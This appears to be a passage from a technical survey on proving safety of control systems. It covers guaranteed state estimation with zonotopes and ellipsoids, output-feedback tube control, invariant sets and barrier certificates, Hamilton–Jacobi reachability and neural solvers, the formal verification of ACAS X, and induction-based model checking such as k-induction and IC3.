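Suppose the state follows x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in either direction and the sensor's error is at most 0.3. After the first reading, the possible states form a range with a radius of 0.3. Without further readings, each step multiplies the radius by 1.2 and adds 0.1, so over five steps it grows to 0.46, 0.65, 0.88, 1.16 and 1.49. The next reading reduces the radius to at most 0.3.

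The resulting range is often narrower than the sensor's error alone would give. If the predicted range is −0.46 to 0.46 and the sensor reads 0.5, the reading is consistent with values from 0.2 to 0.8. Only values from 0.2 to 0.46 fit both ranges, so the radius is 0.13.

A *Kalman filter*, the standard estimator in engineering, also alternates between prediction and correction, but it returns a probability distribution instead of a guaranteed set. It usually relies on sensor errors being independent and averaging out to zero. Suppose the state is constant, the sensor always reads 0.3 too high, and the filter is set up for independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. After 100 readings, the filter gives a standard deviation of 0.015, but its estimate is still off by 0.3. The set estimate still contains the true state because it doesn't rely on errors canceling. Althoff and colleagues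 consider a Kalman filter insufficient for safety-critical systems because it lacks this guarantee.

### When sensors cover only some variables

Suppose a car moves at a constant unknown speed, and a sensor reads its position once per step with an error of up to 0.3. A single reading gives no information about the speed. Two readings one step apart determine it to within 0.6 per step, and two readings ten steps apart to within 0.06. The system is *observable*, meaning noiseless readings over a finite time would determine every variable. It would not be observable if the sensor read only the speed, because those readings could never correct an error in the starting position.

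A weaker property, *detectability*, is enough to keep the error bounded. The sensor may miss some variables as long as errors in them die out by themselves. *Interval-valued estimation for discrete-time linear systems* (2019) points out that for a detectable system, even an unstable one, an engineer can find a gain L that makes the estimation error stable. The estimator, called a *Luenberger observer*, needs no intersection because it predicts the next state and corrects the prediction by L times the difference between the actual and expected readings.

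In the first example, each step multiplies the estimation error by 1.2 − L and adds at most 0.1 + 0.3·L. The long-run limit is 0.62 for L = 0.7 and 0.46 for L = 1.2. No fixed gain can achieve a limit below 0.46, which is also the largest radius one step after a reading when the program intersects the sets.

### Why intersection is the hard operation

Suppose the car's position is known to within 0.3 and its speed to within 1. One step later, the possible states form a zonotope with generators (0.3, 0) and (1, 1), where the first number is position and the second is speed. The position is now uncertain by 1.3 in each direction. A new reading at the centre of this range narrows the position to within 0.3. It also narrows the speed to within 0.6, because the zonotope records that a faster car has travelled further. An upright box doesn't record this link, so the speed would stay uncertain by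 1.

In general, the intersection of a zonotope with a strip isn't a zonotope. Althoff and Rath, in *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, describe an enclosure that Alamo, Bravo and Camacho published in 2005. If C is the row of coefficients that picks out the measured quantity, every state x in the intersection satisfies Cx = y + e for some error e of at most σ. The expression y + e − Cx is then zero, so adding any multiple λ of it leaves x unchanged:

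x = (I − λC)x + λy + λe

Since x lies in the predicted zonotope, the right-hand side lies in a new zonotope with one extra generator, λσ. This enclosure is sound for every list of numbers λ, but its size depends on λ. In the car example, λ = (1, 1) gives the intersection exactly, while λ = (1, 0) leaves the speed uncertain by 1. Programs compute λ to minimise some measure of size, either at every step or once in advance.

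Ellipsoids have a similar problem, because cutting a ball with a strip leaves a shape with curved and flat sides, which the program has to enclose in a new ellipsoid. Constrained zonotopes can represent the intersection exactly, but each reading adds generators and constraints, and finding the range of a single variable requires linear programming.

Althoff and Rath compared these options on a car with six state variables during a double lane change at 15 m/s. The sensors measured lateral acceleration, steering angle and lateral position every 10 ms. The table gives widths relative to the narrowest estimate of each variable.

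| Observer | Side slip (unmeasured) | Lateral position (measured) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotope, with intersection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.2 ms |
| Zonotope, with intersection (gain set in advance) | 2.46 | 1.06 | 0.27 ms |
| Zonotope, Luenberger type | 2.02 | 3.61 | 0.47 ms |
| Ellipsoid, with intersection | 3.21 | 94.3 | 1.1 ms |
| Ellipsoid, Luenberger type | 2.00 | 4.81 | 0.05 ms |

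The ellipsoids did badly on the measured position even though their initial, disturbance and noise sets were smaller than those of the zonotopes. The 3.2 ms for the constrained zonotope excludes the linear programs, which took another 492 ms per step and made the method far too slow for a controller that needs the range of each variable. Intersection methods also cannot finish without the current reading, so a controller needs an additional prediction to cover the delay. Luenberger-type methods compute the next set in advance.

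### Results on nonlinear systems

Holzinger and Althoff ran 14 observers on four nonlinear problems, with a measurement at each of 100 steps. Two of the problems used the Van der Pol oscillator with only one of its two variables measured. The other two modelled water flowing through a chain of tanks.

| Problem | Variables | Measured | Observers that finished | Narrowest on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
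| Oscillator, mildly nonlinear | 2 | 1 | 14 | ellipsoid |
| Oscillator, strongly nonlinear | 2 | 1 | 10 | constrained zonotope |
| 6 tanks | 6 | 3 | 12 | constrained zonotope |
| 30 tanks | 30 | 21 | 3 | interval method |

Five of the observers that failed on the 30 tanks had lasted at least 40 steps. Their enclosures grew until they included impossible values, such as negative water levels, for which the model's square roots are undefined. The best interval method stayed narrow on the same problem, so this growth was excess. Frequent readings don't make up for a poor propagation method, because the excess can build up in variables that no sensor measures.

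The successful interval method, called pDTDI, divides the range of one variable at a time into five slices. With 30 variables, this gives 150 slices, whereas splitting all the variables at once would give 5³⁰ pieces. The method took 326 ms per step, within the 500 ms between readings. A zonotope method that also finished took 1,256 ms, too slow for real-time use.

Other recent methods are designed to make the estimation error easier to bound. *Interval Estimation for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Systems by Zonotope Analysis* (2025) computes the estimate with an ordinary observer and uses zonotopes only to bound its error. *The Invariant Zonotopic Set-Membership Filter for State Estimation on Groups* (2025) chooses coordinates in which the error evolves almost linearly. In simulations with very imprecise starting estimates, this reduced the error of the set's centre by about 50 per cent.

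### What a proof made today can count on

A reading five steps from now will cut the radius in the first example from 1.49 to at most 0.3, but where the narrower range lies depends on the reading, which isn't known in advance. The ranges for all possible readings together still cover the entire predicted range. So if nothing acts on the readings, a proof made today must hold for the same states with or without the sensor.

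Meslem and Martinez (2020) prove in *Interval Predictors for a Class of Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* that the width of their predictions stays bounded without any measurements if the linear part of the dynamics has a spectral radius below 1 and the remaining terms are bounded. But with a factor of 1.2, the width keeps growing unless a controller uses measurements to push the state back.

*Output-feedback tube control* includes both the observer and the controller in the plan. Suppose the controller can add an input u to the example, and it corrects the measured deviation from the plan with the gain of −0.7 used earlier. A sensor error of up to m changes the correction by up to 0.7·m, so the tube's radius r has to satisfy

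r = 0.5·r + 0.1 + 0.7·m

| Sensor error m | Tube radius | Input to reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

These bounds hold for any number of steps. But the earlier actuator could deliver only 0.4 in either direction, so using this gain with it would require a sensor with an error below 0.3.

*Robust output feedback model predictive control of constrained linear systems* (2006) uses a Luenberger observer in this way and bounds the estimation and control errors. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2021), in *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds*, extend the approach to nonlinear systems. Their planner needs three things from the observer:

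- a bound on the present estimation error
- a bound on how far the observer's corrections can move the estimate away from the model's prediction
- a bound on future estimation errors

Suppose the observer is guaranteed to halve its error at each step and then add at most 0.1. An error of up to 1 today will be at most 0.6 after one step and 0.4 after two, and the bound approaches 0.2 over time. A plan can rely on these bounds before any measurements arrive. The measurements may then show that the error is smaller, say at most 0.25 after one step instead of 0.6. Köhler and colleagues use whichever bound is lower, so the new bound never exceeds the one the previous plan relied on. This helps keep the planner recursively feasible.

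A very narrow estimate may therefore be less useful for planning than a wider one with a predictable error. Köhler and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to obtain the last two bounds for observers based on constrained zonotopes and similar sets. Discarding old readings to save memory can also make a later set wider than an earlier plan assumed, leaving the planner without a valid plan.

Recent planners have the same restriction. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025) splits each prediction into a known part and an uncertain part covered by the tube, because future estimates aren't available at planning time. *Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints* (2025) includes the output feedback in its predictions to keep the tube bounded.

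### Learning constants with the same method

A program can treat an unknown constant as another state variable that never changes. Suppose x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w, where a is between 1 and 1.4, w is between -0.1 and 0.1, and the readings are exact. If x goes from 1 to 1.25, a must lie between 1.15 and 1.35. If x then goes from 1.25 to 1.5, a must also lie between 1.12 and 1.28. Together, the readings narrow a to between 1.15 and 1.28.

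Unlike the range for a moving state, this range never widens between readings. But some readings don't narrow it. If x is zero, the next value depends only on the disturbance, so it is consistent with any a. If the supposed constant drifts, as a car's tyre grip does, the program has to widen the range at each step.

Learning can also make a controller possible where a fixed design would fail. The feedback u(k) = −K·x(k) stabilises the system x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) only if a − K lies strictly between −1 and 1. No single gain K works for every a from 0 to 3, but once the data have narrowed a to between 1 and 2.5, K = 1.75 works for all of them. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) requires only that each initially possible system has some suitable gain, instead of the usual single gain that works for all of them, and it reshapes the tube as the data narrow the set.

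### Empty intersections and wrong error bounds

A sensor reading of 0.9 allows only values from 0.6 to 1.2. If the predicted range is −0.46 to 0.46, the two ranges don't overlap, so no state agrees with both the model and the reading. At least one assumption is false. It could be the starting set, the dynamics, the disturbance bound or the sensor's error bound, and the empty intersection doesn't show which. Over-approximation can't be the cause if the calculation is sound, because every enclosure then contains the exact set.

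The test becomes weaker as the predicted range widens. One step after the last reading, a new reading contradicts the model if it is more than 0.76 from the centre of the range. After five steps without readings, it has to be more than 1.79 from the centre. A wide range can therefore leave a faulty sensor undetected, as well as fail to prove safety.

An error bound that is too small can do more harm, because the program may exclude the true state without warning. Suppose the true state stays at 0 and the predicted range is −0.46 to 0.46, but the sensor makes an error of 0.5, above the assumed bound of 0.3. The program intersects the ranges and gets 0.2 to 0.46, which looks more precise than usual but doesn't contain 0. Even if the next two readings are perfect, the program gets 0.14 to 0.3 and then 0.07 to 0.3. All three ranges exclude the true state, but no intersection is empty, so nothing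 signals the mistake. A controller that relies on these ranges has no valid safety guarantee during those steps.

An error bound that is too large keeps the estimate sound but makes it wider. In the output-feedback example, assuming a sensor error of 0.6 instead of 0.3 would widen the tube from 0.62 to 1.04. Reachset conformance can supply a bound, but only for errors that appear in the recordings.

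Köhler and colleagues warn that a single disturbance outside its assumed bound can make the set empty and the estimation problem infeasible. A program could discard the latest reading and continue from the prediction, but this is sound only if the reading was faulty. If the model was wrong, the prediction may already exclude the true state. Köhler and colleagues also derive error bounds from detectability. These bounds don't require the model and the data to match exactly, so they are less fragile when a reading is an outlier.

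## Proving safety for all time with invariant sets and backward reachability

A proof can cover an unlimited horizon without predicting where the system will be. It needs a set of states with three properties:

1. Every allowed starting state lies in the set.
2. No allowed step leads out of the set.
3. The set contains no unsafe state.

The system starts in the set and cannot leave it in one step, so by induction it stays there forever. Engineers also use proofs by induction for software and digital circuits. A set that the system cannot leave once inside is called an *invariant set*. The terminal sets of tube-based planners are one example.

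The proof checks one step from every state in the set, instead of many steps from the starting states. It must still account for disturbances and model errors, but only over that one step, so they can't compound.

If a system stays safe forever, an invariant set that excludes the unsafe states exists, because the states the system can reach form one. That reachable set is usually impossible to compute, so the task is to find a simpler invariant set that contains it and still excludes the unsafe states.

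### A car that can always brake

The car in the earlier planning example can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, or 40 m from 20 m/s. With a fixed obstacle ahead, the safe set therefore contains every state in which the gap d is at least v²/10.

Under full braking, the gap d shrinks at rate v. The speed falls by 5 m/s every second, so the stopping distance v²/10 also shrinks at rate v. The margin d − v²/10 therefore stays constant, and a car that starts in the set stays in it until it stops.

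The set is *control-invariant*, meaning that from each of its states some allowed input keeps the system inside, but a driver can still leave it by accelerating. A controller that acts ten times a second can check whether an action will keep the car in the set for the next 0.1 s, permit it if so, and brake if not. For example, accelerating at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s for 0.1 s takes the car 2.01 m forward and raises its stopping distance to 40.80 m, so the controller can permit it if the gap is at least 42.81 m. The same check works however long the car has been driving.

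If the brakes respond after half a second, the car first travels another v/2 metres, so it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay, it needs 54.35 m. On ice, where it might brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 m even if the brakes respond instantly. The proof covers all future time, but it depends on what the world model assumes about delay, acceleration and braking.

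### Barrier certificates

In continuous time, a state can leave a set only through its boundary. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use Nagumo's theorem to turn this into a test. A closed set is control-invariant if and only if, at every boundary point, some allowed input moves the state inwards or along the boundary.

If the set contains the states where a smooth function h is at least zero, the test is that some input gives h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. For the car, h is d − v²/10. With acceleration u, it changes at the rate

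h′ = −v − v·u/5

At the boundary, this is at least zero only if u is −5 or lower, so a moving car has to brake fully.

The slope of h must be nonzero on the boundary. For example, suppose x′ = 1 and h = −x³, so the set contains all x ≤ 0. At x = 0, h′ = 0, which passes the test, but the state still leaves the set.

A *barrier certificate* for a system with a fixed controller is a function h that satisfies three conditions:

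- h is at least zero at every starting state.
- h is negative at every unsafe state.
- Wherever h is at least zero, h′ ≥ −α(h) for every allowed disturbance, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e^(−t) and never becomes negative.

A *control barrier function* requires only that some input satisfies the third condition at each state. With α(h) = h, a car at 20 m/s may hold its speed when the gap is 60 m. At 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake fully. A controller can apply the permitted input closest to the one the driver wants.

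Finding h is the hard part. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial h, as PRoTECT did for the enzyme model. This method covers every state without sampling, but Wang and colleagues note that it scales poorly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. Geretti and colleagues report that PRoTECT couldn't be applied to their car benchmark, partly because the equations contain a cosine and so aren't polynomial. According to Althoff and colleagues, success also depends on how far away the unsafe states are and how complicated the reachable set's shape is. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

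### Fixed-point iteration

Another approach starts with all the permitted states and repeatedly removes those from which the controller can't guarantee that the system will stay in the set for one more step. If a round removes nothing, what remains is the largest control-invariant set within the permitted states.

Consider again the system x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with x between −2 and 2, inputs of up to 0.4 and disturbances of up to 0.1. If the current set is the range from −r to r, the controller can stay in it for another step from any x with

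1.2·|x| − 0.4 + 0.1 ≤ r

The new limit is therefore (r + 0.3)/1.2. Starting from 2, the limits are 1.92, 1.85, 1.79 and so on, approaching 1.5. The tube controller covers the same range of ±1.5, made up of its terminal set of ±1.3 and its error set of ±0.2.

The limit after k rounds describes the states that the controller can keep safe for k steps. None of these ranges is invariant, because all of them extend beyond ±1.5, so a program that stops early proves safety only for a finite horizon. The program can instead start from a small invariant set, such as ±0.2, and repeatedly add the states from which the controller can certainly enter the set in one step. The limits then rise to 0.42, 0.60, 0.75 and so on towards 1.5. Every one of these ranges is control-invariant, so the program can stop early and still prove safety for all time.

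### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Both versions of this calculation work backwards from a set the system might enter to the states it could come from. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a forward reachable set, as in the earlier methods, is used to verify a system from one particular starting set, while a backward one separates the states from which safety is guaranteed from those where it isn't.

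*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does this for nonlinear systems and sets of any shape. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system out of the unsafe set and the disturbance tries to push it in. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, let the disturbance see the controller's present input before choosing its own, but not the controller's future inputs. This rule ensures that the result covers the worst-case wind, even though real wind doesn't react to the controller.

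A function l(x) scores each state, for example by its distance from the unsafe set, with negative scores inside it. The *value function* V(x, t) is the lowest score reached within time t when both players play optimally from state x. If V is positive, the controller can avoid the unsafe set for at least time t.

Over a short time Δ, the lowest score is either the present one or the lowest one afterwards, so

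V(x, t + Δ) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over w of V(next state, t) }

The change in V caused by moving to the next state is roughly Δ·H, where

H = max over u, min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w)

Here f is the velocity of the state and ∇V is the list of slopes of V along each variable. As Δ shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes the *variational inequality*

min{ H − ∂V/∂t, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

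At every state, at least one of the two terms is zero. If the second is zero, the present moment is the worst one. If the first is zero, the worst moment lies ahead, and V changes with the horizon at the rate H. The input that achieves the maximum in H is the safest.

For the car, l is the gap d and the best input is full braking. Until it stops at t = v/5, the car covers v·t − 2.5·t² metres in t seconds, so V is d − v·t + 2.5·t². The slope of V is 1 in the gap and −t in the speed, so H is −v + 5t, which equals ∂V/∂t as the inequality requires.

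The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which the opponent can force the system into the unsafe set at some time up to t. The backward reachable *set* contains only the states from which the opponent can force it there at exactly time t, so proving safety requires the tube. The table shows the gap below which a collision within the horizon is unavoidable.

| Horizon | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
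|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 27.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 50 m |
| 4 s | 40 m | 80 m |
| 6 s | 40 m | 90 m |
| 60 s | 40 m | 90 m |

For speeds up to 30 m/s, the tube stops growing after 6 s, so a 6 s horizon is enough to determine which states are safe for all time. By then, V equals the earlier barrier function, d − v²/10. In general, if V converges as the horizon grows, the states outside the final tube form the largest control-invariant set that avoids the unsafe states. If a downhill slope can add up to 1 m/s², the opponent always chooses the full 1 m/s², and the same calculation gives v²/8 in place of v²/10.

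Wang and colleagues point out that the limit of V may have jumps, which discounting later times can remove. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that standard theorems for inferring safety from V omit two conditions: unsafe sets should include their boundary, and the velocities that the disturbance can produce at each state should form a convex set. In one of their counterexamples, the disturbance can push left or right at full strength but can't be zero. V is then zero at a state from which the controller can always avoid the obstacle. Hirsch and colleagues don't consider these problems an immediate concern for practitioners.

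### Grids in place of wrapping

A Hamilton–Jacobi solver has no wrapping effect because it never re-encloses a set in a simple shape. It stores the values of V at the points of a fixed grid and updates them at each time step. The tube is the set of states where V is zero or less, so it can be curved, hollow or in several pieces.

Grid size limits this method. With 100 points per axis, six state variables require 10¹² values, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 64 and roughly doubles the number of time steps, because a finer grid needs shorter steps to remain stable. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors, but at 100 points per axis, a hundredfold gain in speed and memory allows only one more variable.

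Grid solutions also contain numerical error, because the solver estimates slopes from differences between neighbouring points. A value that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe. If the solver interpolates between grid points with weighted averages, the minima and maxima in the recursion can't enlarge errors from earlier steps. An error of up to η per step adds up to at most k·η after k steps, so an engineer can count every state with V ≤ k·η as unsafe. This bound grows with the number of steps, so a proof for all time has to check the final set directly, for example with the boundary test, and include a margin for the points between grid points.

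*Decomposition* reduces the number of variables in each calculation. If a six-variable system consists of two independent groups of three, two grids of a million points replace one of 10¹². The groups must be self-contained, because if one input affects both, the separate calculations may assume different values for it. A change of coordinates can also help. Two aircraft flying at the same altitude have six variables between them, but a collision depends only on the three that describe their relative position and heading.

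Set propagation can also run backwards for linear systems. Wetzlinger (2024), in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, gives algorithms whose complexity grows polynomially with the number of variables, and applies them to systems with more than a thousand variables.

### Neural solvers and their checks

*DeepReach* (2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a horizon and returns V. Training reduces how much the network violates the variational inequality at randomly sampled points. According to *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), the computation required depends on how complicated the tube is rather than on the number of variables.

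But the network never satisfies the inequality exactly, and DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train the network to err on the safe side. They construct its output so that V can never exceed l, and penalise values above the true solution more heavily than values below it. They also aim for a small safety margin ε. An exact solution with this margin would never classify an unsafe state as safe, and would underestimate V by at most ε times the horizon.

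The table gives the share of sampled points with an error in the unsafe direction, and the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision. In these runs, a simple controller steered straight ahead until the learned V reached zero, and the safest input then replaced the controller's.

| System (state variables) | Unsafe errors: DeepReach | Unsafe errors: ConDR | Collisions: no override | Collisions: DeepReach | Collisions: ConDR |
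|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative (3) | 25% | 1% | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute (6) | 52% | 3% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles (9) | 49% | 3% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 49% | 3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since nobody had verified that the starting states were safe. But in the six-variable problem, ConDR also collided with an opponent trained to cause collisions in 7.8 per cent of runs from states that a grid solution had shown to be safe. The horizon was only one time unit, so the results don't establish invariance either.

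A separate check can correct a trained network. Givens and colleagues prove that if V violates the inequality by at most δ everywhere, it is too high by at most δ·T over a horizon T. Treating all states with V ≤ δ·T as unsafe is then sound. They could only estimate δ, from 200,000 samples. With 99.9 per cent confidence, their estimate holds on 99 per cent of the sampled region, and nothing limits the error in the rest. The correction also enlarges the unsafe region, which for the three vehicles then fills 25 per cent of the state space with ConDR and 38 per cent with DeepReach.

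*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated logic solver to bound the error over the whole region, and retrains the network on any counterexamples the solver finds. This gives a proof, but only for problems the solver can handle. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) certifies networks with 400 hidden units for related equations, but reports that certification remains difficult in higher dimensions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) aims to prove safety for all time by requiring the learned safe set to be invariant. It first trains the network to shrink that set, which makes the later proof easier.

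### The verification of ACAS X

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed to prevent two aircraft from coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The advice comes from a large table of scores that a program optimised in advance to balance collision risk against unnecessary alerts.

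In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived a formula for each possible advisory. The formula gives the states from which following that advisory for ever avoids a conflict, and it replaces trying to predict every encounter. Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 ft/s, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains 100 ft in about 5.6 s. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least about 4,940 ft apart.

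A proof in the KeYmaera theorem prover then established that no conflict can occur if the system issues only advisories whose formula holds when they are issued. The proof is inductive, so it covers unlimited time and any number of advisories. Checking an entry in the table takes a little arithmetic, without a prediction.

They compared the formulas with all 648.6 billion grid points in version 13 of the table. For an assumed pilot reaction time of three seconds, either the table's advice was safe or no advisory met the conditions at 97.7 per cent of the points. The other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the test although another advisory would have passed.

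In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart. The lower aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and the intruder, 1,200 ft above it, is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the lower aircraft would pass well above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft are 67 ft apart vertically with almost no horizontal separation. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, which the developers set out to correct.

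Most counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore accepted advice that a later advisory could still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. In one, the table's advice to a pilot already descending at 2,000 ft/min is to keep descending. The strongest later advisory, 2,500 ft/min, can't prevent the conflict, but an initial advisory to climb would.

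The proof covers only the formulas. The comparison assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. It checked only the grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. The formulas are also somewhat cautious, so a counterexample isn't always dangerous.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaced the straight-line assumption with a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre within limits, and again proved safety for unlimited time. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the theorem as a test case to show how a proof for one version of a formula can carry over to an equivalent one.

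### When no useful invariant set exists

Sometimes the disturbance is stronger than the controller. If the inputs in the numerical example could reach only 0.08, below the disturbance's 0.1, the fixed-point iteration would leave an empty set after 14 rounds. Even from x = 0, the worst disturbances would push the state past 2 at the fourteenth step. Cleaveland and colleagues note that an aircraft likewise has no strategy that guarantees escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable intruder.

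Other systems depend on a resource that runs out. A drone that has to stay in the air and can't recharge will eventually fail from every starting state, so its safety can be guaranteed only for a finite time. If landing counts as safe, an invariant set can exist, made up of the states with enough charge to reach a landing site.

An invariant set can also be too small to be useful. If a pedestrian might step out from behind any parked car, the largest invariant set may allow only walking pace on a narrow street. The engineer then has to accept slow driving or make stronger assumptions about what pedestrians will do.

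A suitable invariant set may exist even if no one can find it. Because reachability is undecidable in general, no algorithm can always find one or prove that none exists. A search over polynomials of degree four misses a set that requires degree six to describe, and a grid can miss a safe corridor narrower than its spacing.

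## Induction in hardware and software verification

Engineers who verify digital circuits and programs also struggle with long horizons, because predicting more steps takes more computation. Their predictions don't have to add excess uncertainty, however many steps they cover, since a circuit's state is a finite list of bits and the next state follows exactly from the present one and the inputs. To get around the growing computation, engineers made computers search for proofs by induction.

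### Checking a fixed number of steps

*Bounded model checking* looks for a safety violation within a chosen number of steps, k. According to Stanford's *Model Checking*, a set of course slides, Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced it in 1999. The program makes k copies of the rule for one step, links them into a path, and passes the result to a *SAT solver*, which searches for values of true/false variables that make a formula true. The formula is:

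S₀(s₀) and R(s₀, s₁) and … and R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (not P(s₀) or … or not P(sₖ))

The formula describes a path that begins in an allowed starting state, follows the rule R at every step, and violates the safety property P at least once. The central theorem, given in lecture slides from TU Graz (2023), is that the formula has a solution exactly when the system can violate P within k steps. A solution gives the engineer the whole path to the error.

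If no solution exists, the system is safe for k steps. Raising k eventually covers every reachable state of a finite system, but the necessary k can be enormous. An error triggered by the overflow of a 64-bit counter appears only after 2⁶⁴ steps, which take about 585 years at a billion steps per second. Each step also adds another copy of the circuit to the formula, so 1,000 steps of a million-gate circuit give a formula for a billion gates. In *Understanding IC3*, Aaron Bradley calls the method strong at finding violations but "practically incomplete" for proving that there are none.

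### A true property that is not inductive

Bradley explains the alternative with a loop that starts at x = 1 and y = 1 and repeats

x := x + 1 and y := y + x

where both right-hand sides use the old values. The first four states are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 7). The task is to prove that y is always at least 1.

The property y ≥ 1 holds at the start, but induction fails because a state with y ≥ 1 can lead to one with y < 1. For example, the state x = −1, y = 1 is followed by x = 0, y = 0.

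The state (−1, 1) is a *counterexample to induction*. It shows that y ≥ 1 alone is too weak to prove by induction, but it doesn't disprove the property, because the loop never reaches that state. The proof also needs the fact that x never becomes negative. The condition x ≥ 0 holds at the start, and adding 1 preserves it. When x ≥ 0, y can't fall, so the induction succeeds. The states with y ≥ 1 form an invariant set only when x ≥ 0 is also required.

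Sometimes each condition is needed to prove the other. If the loop's first rule is x := x + y instead, x ≥ 0 isn't inductive by itself either, because a negative y could make x negative. But each condition still holds after a step if both held before it. This reasoning isn't circular, because both conditions hold at the start and each step relies only on the state before it.

The proof assumes that x and y are whole numbers of unlimited size. If a real program stores y as a signed 32-bit number, y overflows and turns negative after 65,536 steps. A bounded check of 65,535 steps would miss the overflow.

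### Finding the missing condition automatically

*k-induction*, which Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck published in 2000, strengthens the assumption instead of the property:

1. Use bounded model checking to confirm that the first k states satisfy P.
2. Ask the solver whether k consecutive states that satisfy P, starting anywhere, can be followed by one that violates it.
3. If they can't, P holds for all time. If they can, raise k and repeat.

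Suppose an unreachable state A leads to another unreachable state, B, and B leads to an error. Ordinary induction fails because of B, and k-induction with k = 2 fails because of the path from A to B. If nothing leads to A, k-induction succeeds with k = 3.

This method fails on Bradley's loop. The states (−3, 6), (−2, 3) and (−1, 1) all satisfy y ≥ 1 but lead to (0, 0), which does not, and a longer path of the same kind exists for every k. In a finite system, some k is always enough to prove a true property if the solver considers only paths without repeated states. Bradley notes that this k is sometimes small but can be prohibitively large.

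Ken McMillan's 2003 *interpolation* method builds an over-approximation, F, of the reachable states. F begins as the set of starting states, and a solver checks whether any state in F can reach a violation within k steps. If none can, the program extracts an *interpolant* from the solver's proof. This formula covers every state one step from F but no state that could reach a violation in the remaining k − 1 steps. The program adds the states the interpolant covers to F and repeats the check. When an interpolant adds no new states, F is an invariant set that excludes every violation.

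In Bradley's loop, the first step leads to (2, 2). The interpolant might be "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1", which finishes the proof in the next round, or "x = 2 and y = 2", which adds only one state. If the solver finds a path to a violation from the enlarged F, that path may start in a state that the interpolant added but the loop never reaches. The model checker then raises k and starts again, which gives tighter interpolants.

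Bradley's own algorithm, *IC3*, followed in 2011. It is also known as *property-directed reachability*. IC3 keeps a list of sets called frames, and frame i contains every state that the system can reach in at most i steps. It then works as follows:

1. It asks the solver whether any state in the last frame can violate P in one step.
2. If a state s can, it looks for a simple condition that excludes s, holds at the start, and survives one more step given what the frame already guarantees. It adds this condition to the frames.
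3. If an earlier state t leads to s and prevents this, it excludes t first. A chain that leads back to a starting state is a real violation.
4. When no state in the last frame can violate P, it opens a new frame and carries forward every condition that still holds one step later.
5. It stops when two neighbouring frames are equal, because that frame is then an invariant set.

On Bradley's loop, the first counterexample could again be (−1, 1). The condition x ≥ 0 excludes it and still holds after every later step, so the frames soon become equal. The original algorithm works with bits rather than whole numbers, but the reasoning is the same.

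In *IC3*, Somenzi and Bradley describe the result as a sequence of small, relatively easy lemmas. Each question to the solver concerns a single step, so the program needs little memory and no copies of the step rule, according to TU Graz's *Property-Directed Reachability or IC3* (2026). Bounded model checking often finds bugs faster, but Bradley reports that in industry IC3 has found deep bugs that other formal techniques couldn't.

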